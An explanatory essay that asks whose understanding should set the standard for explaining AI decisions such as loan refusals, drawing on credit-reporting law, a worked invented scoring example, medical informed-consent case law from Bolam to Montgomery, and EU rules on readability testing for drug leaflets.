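# Whose understanding should define an adequate explanation of an AI decision

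## One decision, three audiences and several kinds of explanation

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why an automated system produced a particular output, such as a failing score for a bank loan application or a hospital scan marked as suspicious. Much of the demand for such accounts comes from law. Creditors in the United States have had to state their principal reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) recount in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. In the European Union, a case arose when an Austrian telephone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of how the decision came about,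 according to Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision*. An EU directive on consumer credit goes further by giving loan applicants the right to receive a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of an automated assessment, to put their own point of view and to ask for a review (Council of the European Union). Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

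An explanation can be clear to the person who wrote it but not to the person who receives it, and it can be clear to everybody and still be wrong. Whether an explanation is good enough therefore has to be judged by somebody's understanding, and there is no agreement about whose. Medical law has a long history of similar disputes over which facts are material, meaning important enough to a patient's decision that the doctor must disclose them.

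### Three audiences

*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs, to improve it. The passenger wants to know that the car swerved to save a life. A court wants to know which rule led to the crash and who has to pay for the wall. An answer written for one of them is of little use to the others.

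The simplest way to tell these audiences apart is by what each has to do after reading the explanation. The affected person, such as a loan applicant or a patient, is the one the AI-based decision is about. She can contest the decision by correcting a fact, disputing a reason or seeking a review, or she can adapt to it by changing something and applying again. The operator, such as a loan officer or a radiologist, uses the output at work and can accept or override it. Operators are often short of time and may have to answer for what they do. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report on explainable AI (XAI) from a European centre for research on regulation, gives the example of a bank officer who needs to understand why software has rated a customer a money-laundering risk before reporting that customer to the police. The auditor, who may be a regulator,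 a court or an outside evaluator, checks the system independently. Auditors approve a system or sanction the organisation responsible for it, so they usually need to know about many decisions at once.

That organisation may be the provider, which builds the system, or the deployer, which uses it to make decisions. In lending, the deployer is the bank, which has to send the applicant its reasons for refusing her.

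The audiences also differ in what they already know. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) rates operators as high in knowledge of their field and low in technical knowledge, auditors as middling in both, and affected people as low in both. These are generalisations, since a refused loan applicant may be an accountant. The paper also lists a fourth group, the engineers who develop the system, and CERRE reports that most research on explanation has concentrated on their needs. Gilpin and colleagues point out that engineers can make do with partial explanations because they can run experiments on the model, but a refused applicant has only the bank's letter.

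### Faithfulness and intelligibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Intelligibility is how well the intended reader can understand and use the explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other.

A neural network is a model that passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations governed by a huge number of numerical weights. A complete printout of the weights and calculations would be perfectly faithful but unreadable. CERRE notes that the raw values mean nothing to a reader even in very basic networks.

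The opposite failure, an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful to how the model reached its prediction, is easier to miss. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a text generator that has learned from human-written explanations to explain a model's predictions. Its output will resemble human reasons, but nothing guarantees that it matches the calculation behind the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such an explanation next to a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting. The problem has grown with language models, which produce fluent explanations of their own answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these explanations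 can persuade people while missing the computations that influenced the output.

Jacovi and Goldberg contrast faithfulness with plausibility, meaning how convincing people find an explanation. Plausibility is not quite the same as intelligibility, because an applicant may understand that the bank marked her down for moving house recently and still think the reason absurd. Conversely, Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 psychology experiment in which people were satisfied with empty statements that had only the grammatical form of an explanation.

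Readers cannot detect an unfaithful explanation just by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that readers who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve readers' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the words that mattered to a model. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users learn to trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible, so they make better decisions, although the highlighting never reflects how the model decided. For this reason, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns plain-language descriptions of a model's internal activity, requires an independent check that could refute the explanation.

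Faithfulness has its own limits. Gilpin and colleagues mention an image-highlighting method that, applied to cancer scans, may pick out the name of the hospital printed on the image. That explanation accurately reflects a faulty model. A correct explanation can also mislead a reader it does not suit. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) points to studies in which people relied on a system inappropriately even though the evidence they were shown was technically sound.

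### A loan decision worked through

An invented loan decision shows how several faithful explanations of the same refusal can differ. A bank scores each applicant with this formula:

score = 300 + 3 × (income in thousands of euros) − 30 × (late payments) + (months at current address) − (debt ratio in percentage points)

An applicant needs 320 points. Lenders have long used factors like the one in the address rule, though the rule may look odd. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes the legislative history of the American credit law, which gives "short residence in the area" as an example of a reason that refused applicants would benefit from knowing.

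The applicant earns 28,000 euros, has two late payments on record, has lived at her address for 14 months and has a debt ratio of 40%. Her score is 300 + 84 − 60 + 14 − 40 = 298. She is 22 points short, and the bank refuses the loan.

The formula is what CERRE and others call a global explanation, since it covers the whole system. The applicant will more likely want a local explanation, an account of her own result. There are several ways to give one.

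A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. With one fewer late payment, she would have scored 328. She would have reached 320 with about 7,334 euros more income, a debt ratio of 18%, or another 22 months at the same address.

Barocas and colleagues show why these statements should not simply be read as advice, since a change in an input is not the same as an action. In their example, a borrower who takes a better-paid job raises their income but also resets their length of employment. The invented applicant has a similar problem. If she moves to another city for a job that pays 8,000 euros more, she gains 24 points for income, loses her 14 for address, and fails again with 308. She cannot undo a late payment, but she can dispute one that the bank recorded by mistake, and winning would be enough to get her the loan.

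A feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for the difference between the output and a comparison output. Suppose the bank compares her with the average approved applicant, who earns 34,000 euros, has 0.5 late payments, has spent 40 months at one address and has a debt ratio of 30%. That profile scores 397, which is 99 points above hers. Suppose instead that the bank compares her only with people who narrowly passed, and that their average profile scores 325.

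| Input | Refused applicant | Average approved applicant | Her points relative to that average | Average narrow pass | Her points relative to that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 28,000 euros | 34,000 euros | −18 | 29,000 euros | −3 |
| Late payments | 2 | 0.5 | −45 | 1.8 | −6 |
| Months at address | 14 | 40 | −26 | 30 | −16 |
| Debt ratio | 40% | 30% | −10 | 38% | −2 |
| Total score | 298 | 397 | −99 | 325 | −27 |

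Correct calculations can identify the applicant's main problem as late payments when she is compared with approved applicants in general, and as her address when she is compared with those who narrowly passed.

American lenders have to make this choice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, describes two acceptable methods in *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official interpretation of the rule on refusal notices. One compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other with all applicants. Lenders may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a comparison close to the pass mark because, they say, a refusal notice should direct applicants to where they fell short of qualifying. They examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that permits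 such a comparison, although its published example uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input. The mathematics does not settle which applicants to use for comparison. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares two ways of choosing reference applicants from those who narrowly passed, and notes that neither follows from the rule for dividing up the score.

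Under the same official interpretation, a faithful explanation may contain very little. The stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, but the CFPB lets a creditor write only "length of residence", without adding that the residence was too short. Our applicant's letter could meet that requirement without telling her that 22 more months would have been enough.

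Barocas and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of explanation by their purposes. The American "principal reasons" justify the decision by identifying what counted against the applicant, whether or not she can change it. Counterfactuals are meant to guide her next application. Her debt ratio comes last in both attributions, but it may be the input she can control most.

An auditor cannot learn from any of this whether the address rule disadvantages recent migrants. The formula does show how much the rule could matter, since ten years at one address earn 120 points, as much as 40,000 euros of income, while someone who arrived in the country a year ago can earn at most 12. The auditor also needs refusal rates for migrants and for everyone else, and repayment records to check whether time at an address predicts default. The law also affects which findings count against the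 bank. According to the notice on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule of April 2026 removed the "effects test" from the American credit regulation and declared that the underlying Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule falls more heavily on one group. A European auditor might treat the same figures differently.

### When there is no formula to read

The bank's formula is easy to explain because its parts add up. A late payment costs every applicant 30 points. In a neural network, the effect of one input generally depends on the others, so nobody can read a fixed number of points for each input off the weights. The bank then has to rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the fact, often by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. A short list of reasons is an approximation, but a single counterfactual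 can still be exact, since anyone with access to the model can run the altered application and see the result.

An attribution needs a rule for dividing effects that several inputs produce together. One common rule, the Shapley value, switches the inputs one by one from the comparison profile to the applicant's values, in every possible order, and averages the change each input makes. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley value splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons will name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would take the full 4 off the score. If that figure was a mistake, the notice gives the applicant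 no reason to check it.

Tests of faithfulness have a similar problem. A test of "sufficiency" keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the model still supports its output. A test of "comprehensiveness" removes those inputs and checks whether that support drops. Suppose a model imposes a penalty if either of two faults is present, the applicant has both, and the explanation names one. The explanation passes the sufficiency test, because the named fault alone triggers the penalty, but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the other fault still triggers it when the named one is removed. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general demand for faithfulness is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims and what it is for. Jacovi and Goldberg had already reached a compatible view. Since any such explanation loses information, they propose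 asking whether it is faithful enough to be useful in practice. Usefulness depends on the reader, so even faithfulness, the more technical of the two qualities, cannot be assessed without some idea of who the reader is.

Dhar and colleagues try to match methods to readers. They assign counterfactuals to operators, auditors and affected people, and most attribution methods to developers and auditors. They assign mechanistic explanations, which trace a network's internal structures, to developers. The scheme is a sensible starting point, though American credit law has for decades required lenders to send refused applicants something very like an attribution.

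### The competing views

Some argue that an explanation is adequate only if the person affected by the decision can use it to contest the decision or adapt to it. Others put the operator first, because the operator can still stop a bad decision before it does harm and so needs an explanation good enough to show when to override the system. Those who favor the auditor reply that neither the affected person nor the operator can tell a true explanation from a convincing false one, or see a pattern across thousands of cases, so adequacy should depend on what an independent expert can verify. Still others think no single audience should set the standard, and would hold the provider and deployer to a separate one for each audience.

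## How medical law moved from the doctor's judgment to the patient's

A surgeon who recommends an operation usually knows its risks far better than the patient and has to choose which ones to mention. If the surgeon leaves out a risk and the patient then suffers that harm, a court may have to decide whether the omission was negligent. Under the professional standard, the surgeon said enough if a responsible body of doctors would have said no more. Under the reasonable-patient standard, the surgeon had to disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would have found significant. Between 1980 and 2015, the highest courts of Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom all adopted the reasonable-patient standard. Many American states did not, and even the courts that adopted it left doctors a good deal of control.

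### Leaving disclosure to the profession

The professional standard is often called the Bolam test, after an English trial of 1957. Lord Scarman described the trial in *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors and Ors* (1985), a decision of the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. A voluntary patient in a mental hospital suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass an electric current through the brain. He complained that the staff had not given him a relaxant drug, restrained him, or warned him of the risks. The hospital's practice was to say very little and wait for questions. One expert witness said that full details "may drive a patient away". The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of skilled medical men accepts as proper, and the jury found for the hospital. That body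 did not have to be a majority, so a doctor could win even if many equally competent colleagues would have given the warning.

Mrs Sidaway's case tested whether that rule should govern warnings as well as treatment. In 1974 a neurosurgeon, Murray Falconer, operated on her neck to relieve persistent pain. The operation carried a 1 to 2% risk of damage to a nerve root or the spinal cord. Damage to the cord was the more serious risk, with a chance of less than 1%. Her spinal cord was damaged, and she was partly paralysed. The trial judge found that Falconer had probably warned her about the nerve root, but had not mentioned the cord or told her that the operation was optional. Falconer had died before the trial, so he could not explain why. Even her own expert witness agreed that a responsible body of neurosurgeons would not have mentioned the risk to the cord.

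All five judges in the House of Lords ruled against her, for different reasons. Lord Diplock applied the Bolam test without reservation. He thought choosing which risks to mention was as much a matter of professional skill as the surgery itself, and that a warning could only deter the patient from treatment her doctor believed she needed. He said that judges naturally want to hear about every risk because they are highly educated and used to making up their own minds. He also objected that courts requiring "informed consent" still excused doctors from mentioning the general dangers of surgery and anaesthesia, although these can kill. He asked what principle required consent to be informed about some real risks and not others, and who would decide which were which.

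Lord Bridge, with whom Lord Keith agreed, accepted the Bolam test as the main rule but allowed two exceptions. A doctor had to answer a patient's direct question truthfully and as fully as the patient required. A judge could also decide that a risk, such as a 10% risk of a stroke, was so obviously necessary to an informed choice that no reasonably prudent doctor would leave it out. Lord Templeman held that the court should decide whether a patient had enough information to reach a balanced judgment. He thought anyone who knew she was having a major operation near her spinal cord would realise it might injure the cord.

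Only Lord Scarman rejected the Bolam test outright for warnings. English law already gave patients the right to refuse an operation, and a surgeon who went ahead without consent committed an assault. He argued that it would be strange to give the patient the decision but let doctors determine whether she received the information she needed to make it. The decision also depended on more than medicine, since a patient might have family, business or social responsibilities that the doctor knew little or nothing about. Mrs Sidaway lost even on Lord Scarman's approach, because she had not proved that the risk to the cord was great enough for a prudent patient to consider it significant.

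### The North American alternative

Lord Scarman took much of his reasoning from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI typist with severe pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon, William Spence, recommended removing part of a vertebra but did not tell him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied that it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches when the case came to trial nine years later. Spence testified that mentioning the risk was bad practice, because patients might refuse surgery they needed or become too distressed for it to succeed.

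The trial judge ended the case before the jury could decide it. The D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial and explained why medical custom should not determine what a patient is told. It doubted that doctors had any real custom on the matter, and suspected that witnesses who described one might only be giving their own opinions. Patients also differ too much for a general practice to determine what each one needs to know. More fundamentally, professional custom has special authority only where doctors are using medical skill, and whether to tell a patient about a danger is often not a medical judgment.

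The court therefore divided the work between experts and jurors. Doctors would testify about how likely a risk was and how much harm it could do. Jurors could decide without expert testimony whether a risk of that kind would matter to someone choosing a treatment. Doctors did not have to describe every risk, and they could leave out dangers such as infection that people of average sophistication already know about. The test was what a reasonable person would consider significant, in what the doctor knew or should have known to be the patient's position. The court declined to hold doctors to what the individual patient would have thought important, since they would have to guess.

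The Supreme Court of Canada adopted a similar standard in *Reibl v. Hughes* (1980). Reibl's surgeon recommended an operation to avert a threatened stroke. According to Lord Templeman in *Sidaway*, the operation had a 10% chance of causing the stroke it was meant to prevent and a 4% chance of killing the patient, and Reibl should have been told of both risks. The operation left him paralysed. He had been a year and a half short of a lifetime pension, according to a 2013 Ontario judgment reproduced by the legal research company Alexi. The operation was not strictly necessary at that time, and Reibl said he would at least have waited for the pension. The surgeon could not have known from his medical training how much those 18 months mattered to Reibl. Chief Justice Laskin wrote that letting medical experts decide which risks were material would "hand over to the medical profession the entire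 question" of how much doctors must disclose.

### A patient who feared for her good eye

The reasonable-patient standard can miss something that matters to a patient but would not matter to most people in her position. Lord Scarman thought a doctor's ethical duty was to tell the actual patient what she would find significant. He settled for the reasonable patient because he believed courts could not work with anything more subjective. Seven years later, Australian judges found a way to take account of both the reasonable patient and the actual one.

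*Rogers v. Whitaker*, decided by the High Court of Australia in 1992, concerned Maree Whitaker, who had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at the age of nine. A surgeon, Christopher Rogers, advised her that an operation would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore significant sight. He did not mention sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation of the other eye that followed about one in 14,000 such operations. Whitaker developed it and lost the sight in her good eye, which left her almost totally blind.

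She had questioned Rogers "incessantly" about complications, and the day before the operation she asked whether her good eye could be covered to protect it. But she never specifically asked whether surgery on one eye could damage the other, and Rogers testified that it had not occurred to him to mention the condition. Some reputable doctors testified that they would have warned her and others that they would not, which would have been enough to protect Rogers under the Bolam test.

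The High Court of Australia upheld her award of about 808,000 dollars. Its judges pointed out that the Bolam test made a patient's questions irrelevant in principle, because medical opinion determined what a doctor must disclose and a patient's wish to know did not alter that opinion. Yet even the judges who had applied the test in *Sidaway* thought that doctors should answer questions truthfully, which suggested that the test was wrong. The Australian judges thought that doctors need skill to diagnose, to treat, and to put information into words the patient can follow, but not merely to disclose a risk. They held that a risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, or if the doctor knows or should know that it would probably matter to this particular patient.

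### Montgomery and the two-part test

Thirty years after *Sidaway*, the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) brought the same test into British law. Nadine Montgomery was a little over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies larger. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head emerges but the shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. When this happened, the baby had about a 0.2% chance of nerve injury in the arm. The chance of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped umbilical cord was below 0.1%.

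Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan did not mention shoulder dystocia. She explained at trial that serious harm to the baby was very unlikely, that diabetic women who heard about the condition would all ask for a caesarean section, and that caesareans were not in their interests. She would have offered one if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. Her estimate was 3.9 kilograms, but she had calculated it for five days before the planned birth, and she accepted in court that an estimate for the right date would have exceeded her limit.

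The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms, and his shoulder became stuck. He was deprived of oxygen for some or all of the 12 minutes it took McLellan to deliver him, and he has cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm. A caesarean would have prevented both. The damages were £5.25 million, according to *A reasonable patient* (Gilmartin, 2015).

The Scottish courts had ruled for the health board. They relied on expert witnesses who supported McLellan's silence, and held that Montgomery's worries did not amount to the direct questions that Lord Bridge had said a doctor must answer. The UK Supreme Court found it perverse to make disclosure depend on such questions, because the patients who know least about the risks need the information most but cannot ask for it. Many patients are also too intimidated to question a doctor.

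The justices agreed that doctors should judge what the risks of a treatment are, but said this did not entitle them to decide whether to discuss those risks, because the patient is entitled to decide which risks to run. Under the Bolam test, two doctors with identical views of the science could lawfully tell their patients different amounts because one respected patients' choices less. The justices also rejected the assumption that patients could not understand medical matters, since many read about their conditions online and the law required leaflets in medicine packets. Lady Hale added that McLellan's opinion of caesareans seemed to her to be a judgment that vaginal birth was morally preferable, rather than a purely medical view, and that a patient could reasonably disagree.

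Taking the patient's viewpoint also changed which risk mattered. The Scottish judges had focused on the tiny chance of a catastrophic injury to the baby. The UK Supreme Court looked at the 9 to 10% chance of shoulder dystocia itself, which is an emergency for the mother too. Possible remedies include pushing the baby back into the womb and cutting through the joint between the mother's pubic bones. In 11% of shoulder dystocia cases, the mother has a haemorrhage after the birth.

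The resulting test, which Lord Kerr and Lord Reed set out in the main judgment, has two parts, and a risk is material if it satisfies either:

- A reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider the risk significant.
- The doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would probably consider it significant.

The patient's "position" includes facts such as Montgomery's diabetes and height. The second part of the test adds personal concerns that the doctor knows about or should have noticed, such as Whitaker's fear for her good eye. A patient who has an unusual reason to fear a minor side effect, but gives no sign of it, may have no claim if the doctor does not mention the side effect. When a case comes to court, a judge decides what a reasonable patient would have thought, so materiality is not left entirely to the patient.

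Lord Kerr and Lord Reed added three points about how doctors should apply the test. One was that no percentage separates material risks from immaterial ones. Whether a risk is material also depends on the nature of the harm, its effect on the patient's life, how much she wants the benefits of the treatment and what the alternatives are. So a risk of one in 14,000 could be material for Whitaker even though a much larger risk might not be material for someone else.

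They also held that advising a patient requires a dialogue. The doctor must make the information comprehensible, and does not fulfil this duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or collecting a signature on a consent form. Whether patients understand what doctors tell them is a separate, empirical question.

Finally, they kept the "therapeutic exception" narrow. A doctor may withhold a risk if she reasonably believes that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. She may not withhold it merely because the patient might then make a choice she thinks is wrong, which was McLellan's reason for keeping quiet.

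### The case for the professional standard

Defenders of the professional standard have better arguments than "doctor knows best". Lord Bridge accepted that the patient had the right to decide. But he worried that doctors cannot bring every patient up to their own level of knowledge, and that patients might give too much weight to a remote risk if a doctor volunteered it, even if the doctor called it remote. He considered working out how to help a particular patient make a rational choice a clinical skill.

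The UK Supreme Court agreed that explaining risks well takes skill, but did not think this entitled doctors to decide whether to explain them at all. A doctor who thinks a patient is exaggerating a danger can tell her so and still recommend the treatment. The D.C. Circuit had earlier objected that a doctor who stays silent for fear of a refusal "presumes instability or perversity for even the normal patient". These replies are persuasive where the doctor simply fears the patient will choose differently, but they do not show that patients weigh small probabilities well.

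A more practical objection is that a short consultation leaves little time to discuss risks fully. The justices answered that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had long asked for much the same thing in its guidance, and that hurried doctors most needed a legal duty to make them pause. They added that other countries already had such a rule and that medical practice there had "presumably adjusted", an assumption for which they cited no evidence. Another objection was that some patients would rather trust their doctors than hear what might go wrong. The justices answered that a patient can decline to discuss the risks, and the doctor may then leave them out.

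The hardest objection to answer is that a test based on what patients would want to know invites hindsight. Every patient who sues has already suffered the harm, which makes it easy to think that any sensible person would have wanted to hear about the risk. A doctor can find out beforehand what colleagues would disclose, but not what a judge will later think a reasonable patient would have wanted to know. Lord Bridge called the American test "so imprecise as to be almost meaningless" and predicted that nobody would be able to forecast the results of lawsuits. The D.C. Circuit had tried to limit the problem by insisting that courts judge doctors on what they could have foreseen. The UK Supreme Court conceded that its rule would make cases less predictable, but accepted this in order to protect patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid.

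### Who decides which treatments to discuss

*Montgomery* also obliged doctors to discuss reasonable alternatives to the treatment they recommend, but it did not settle who decides which alternatives are reasonable. The UK Supreme Court considered that question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A man went into hospital twice with chest pains and later died. His family argued that his cardiologist should have discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with him as a treatment for pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. She had not discussed them because, in her professional judgment, they were not appropriate for him.

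The justices unanimously applied the Bolam test. A doctor does not have to discuss a treatment that she considers unreasonable for the patient, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports her and its view stands up to logical analysis. But she cannot simply tell the patient about the options she prefers (Crown Office Chambers, *McCulloch*, 2023).

Suppose a condition has six possible treatments, and a doctor, with respectable professional support, considers three of them reasonable. She has to discuss all three and their material risks, including the two treatments she would not choose. She can leave out the other three, even if the patient would have been very interested in them. Professional opinion therefore determines which treatments she has to discuss, but what she has to say about each depends on the patient's perspective.

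This is consistent with *Montgomery*, where nobody doubted that a caesarean was a reasonable option, and McLellan would have performed one if her patient had asked. But under *McCulloch*, a doctor's judgment can still limit what a patient is told. If doctors disagree about whether a treatment is reasonable, two patients with the same illness may lawfully hear about different options, and neither is likely to realise that anything is missing. The best defence of the rule is that judging whether a drug suits a patient's condition depends on medical knowledge, unlike judging how much she minds a risk.

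### Proving that silence caused the harm

To win her case, a patient has to show that the doctor should have mentioned a risk, that the risk came true, and that a proper warning would have prevented the harm, usually because she would have refused the treatment.

The D.C. Circuit was wary of relying on patients' own testimony about whether they would have refused treatment if warned of the risk. Someone who is already paralysed can only guess what he would have decided before the operation, and bitterness may affect his answer. The court therefore chose an objective test, under which the patient must show that a prudent person in his position would have declined the treatment after an adequate warning. His own testimony is relevant but should not dominate. The test protects doctors from hindsight, but it is hard to reconcile with the court's statement that patients may refuse treatment for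 any reason that appeals to them. Under the test, a patient whose reason would not have persuaded a prudent person cannot recover damages.

The Canadian court softened the objective test by considering the patient's particular circumstances. Alexi's *The issue of causation in Reibl v. Hughes* reproduces a passage in which Chief Justice Laskin counted the patient's approaching pension as a "special consideration", though one that a court should still view objectively. In Australia, by contrast, the trial judge believed that Whitaker herself would have refused surgery. The High Court of Australia noted in 2001 that causation had never been a serious issue in her case because of her anxious concern about the risks.

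In *Montgomery*, the trial judge did not believe that Montgomery would have chosen a caesarean if she had known about shoulder dystocia, partly because she said that she was "not arrogant enough to demand" one. The UK Supreme Court seldom overturns findings of fact, but it overturned this one because her doctor, McLellan, had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean if she had known. McLellan had withheld the information because she expected that request.

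*Chester v Afshar* (2004), which the UK Supreme Court summarised in *Montgomery*, extended causation further. A surgeon did not warn his patient that an operation carried a 1 to 2% risk of cauda equina syndrome, a serious nerve injury, and she developed it. If warned, she would have sought further advice and not had the operation when she did. But she might have agreed to it later at the same risk, so the surgeon's silence had not made the operation more dangerous. A majority of the House of Lords nevertheless found causation. On a stricter view, a surgeon could fail to warn such a patient and never owe her damages. The Supreme Court did not need to decide whether the same reasoning could have helped Montgomery.

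### Has the standard changed the results of lawsuits?

American states were slow to follow the *Canterbury* decision. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged in 1972 that most courts that had addressed the question looked to medical custom. In 1981 the legal scholar Gerald Robertson reported that only a minority of states had adopted the reasonable-patient standard, a finding that both Lord Scarman and Lord Bridge cited in *Sidaway*. Robertson also found that states had increasingly passed laws since 1975 to restrict the doctrine of informed consent. Lord Scarman attributed the resistance to the growth in malpractice suits and the fear of "defensive medicine", in which doctors choose the legally safest treatment even when they do not think it is best for the patient.

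Canada's experience suggests that patients gained much less in court than doctors had feared. *Informed Consent Ten Years Later* (Robertson, 1991) analysed 117 cases from Canada's common-law provinces, beginning with *Reibl*, in which patients alleged a negligent failure to disclose. Almost half were unreported. The courts dismissed the disclosure claim in 82% of the cases, including all 23 from 1990 and 1991. By comparison, patients won about 54% of all Canadian malpractice claims that went to trial between 1976 and 1986.

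Courts were willing to find that doctors had said too little. They held that one patient should have been told about a risk of between one in 40,000 and one in 100,000 of a fatal reaction to a dye used in X-ray imaging. In another case, a judge held that a surgeon should have made sure that a 75-year-old patient clearly understood a risk to her hearing. Robertson found only one reported case in which a court let a doctor tone down a warning because of the patient's emotional state. But patients lost 25 of the 45 cases in which a doctor had negligently failed to disclose something, because the courts thought a reasonable person would have accepted the treatment anyway.

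The new standard also did not seem to produce many lawsuits of its own. Only 13 of the 117 patients relied solely on a failure to disclose. Robertson concluded that most patients probably added the complaint to strengthen a claim about bad treatment, although he acknowledged that American research, especially Patricia Danzon's, suggested otherwise. His figures cover only claims that reached a judgment, so they leave out settlements, and he did not compare them with similar disclosure cases from before 1980. They also cannot show whether doctors began to tell patients more, and Robertson considered the effect on medical practice unclear.

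Robertson thought patients lost because judges expected a reasonable patient to trust her doctor. In an Ontario case, the court reasoned that people tend to consent to what their doctors recommend, "human nature being what it is". Judges also gave weight to doctors who testified that most of their patients went ahead after hearing the risks. He found this hard to reconcile with the reasons for abandoning the professional standard. Medical opinion no longer determined what a patient should have been told, but it often helped persuade the court that the information would not have changed her decision.

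## How medical law divides information among regulators, clinicians and patients

Before a doctor discusses a medicine with a patient, the manufacturer has already described it in writing for several different readers. It sends its evidence to a regulator, gives doctors a technical summary and puts a plain-language leaflet for patients in the box. Each document has its own test of adequacy, and some people propose that explanations of AI decisions should be judged similarly.

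### One bleeding risk in four versions

Suppose a company wants to sell a new blood-thinning tablet in the European Union, and the tablet's main danger is bleeding. The company gives the fullest account of that danger in its application dossier, which covers manufacturing, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials. The trial reports can run to thousands of pages and list each serious bleed.

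Doctors and pharmacists get a much shorter document, the summary of product characteristics. It covers what the drug treats, the doses, who must not take it, which other drugs interact with it, and its side effects. Bleeding gums might be listed as "common", which by convention means they affect between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients. Another entry might advise a lower dose for people with kidney disease.

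The leaflet has to agree with that summary but is written for patients. "Common" becomes "may affect up to 1 in 10 people", and the entry on kidney disease becomes an instruction to tell the doctor about any kidney problems before taking the tablets. The simpler wording loses some accuracy because it leaves out the lower limit given in the doctor's version. A side effect seen in 1 patient in 90 gets the same phrase as one seen in 1 in 11.

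Every patient gets the same leaflet, so the doctor has to add whatever is material to the individual patient. For example, a risk of bleeding may matter more to a butcher, who works with knives, than to an accountant.

| Disclosure | Reader | Who checks it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dossier | Regulator | Expert assessors, before approval | The evidence does not show that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks |
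| Summary of product characteristics | Doctors and pharmacists | The regulator, before approval | The text omits or misstates something a doctor needs to prescribe safely |
| Leaflet | Patients and carers | The company tests it on users, and the regulator reviews the results | The text conflicts with the summary, or users cannot find, understand and act on the information |
| Conversation | One patient | Nobody beforehand, but a court if the patient sues | The doctor leaves out a material risk |

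A regulator's acceptance of the dossier does not show that anyone can follow the leaflet, and patients who find the leaflet clear still cannot tell whether the trials behind it were sound.

### Testing leaflets on the people who will use them

EU law gives patients, and not only experts, a role in deciding whether a medicine's leaflet is clear. Under the main directive on medicines, as amended in 2004, the leaflet must reflect the results of consultations with "target patient groups", and the company must send those results to the regulator. The leaflet must also enable users to act appropriately, with a health professional's help where necessary.

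A European Commission readability guideline, republished by the Kosovo Medicines Agency (2025), describes one way to meet this requirement. An interviewer gives each of at least 20 people a full-colour mock-up of the leaflet and asks questions, usually 12 to 15, such as what to do after missing a dose. Participants have to find each answer, put it in their own words and describe what they would do. The questions avoid the leaflet's phrasing so that nobody can succeed just by matching words. According to the Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Readability testing and bridging*, testers often treat information as not found if a participant needs more than two minutes to locate it.

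The Commission tells companies to exclude doctors, nurses and pharmacists when they test leaflets, and to try to include people who find written information difficult. It reasons that a leaflet the least able readers can use will work for everyone else.

The usual success criterion is that 90% of participants can find the information and 90% of those can show that they understand it. Since 90% of 90% is 81%, the Commission translates this into 16 people out of 20. Each question must meet that threshold separately, so good answers about storage cannot make up for bad ones about overdoses.

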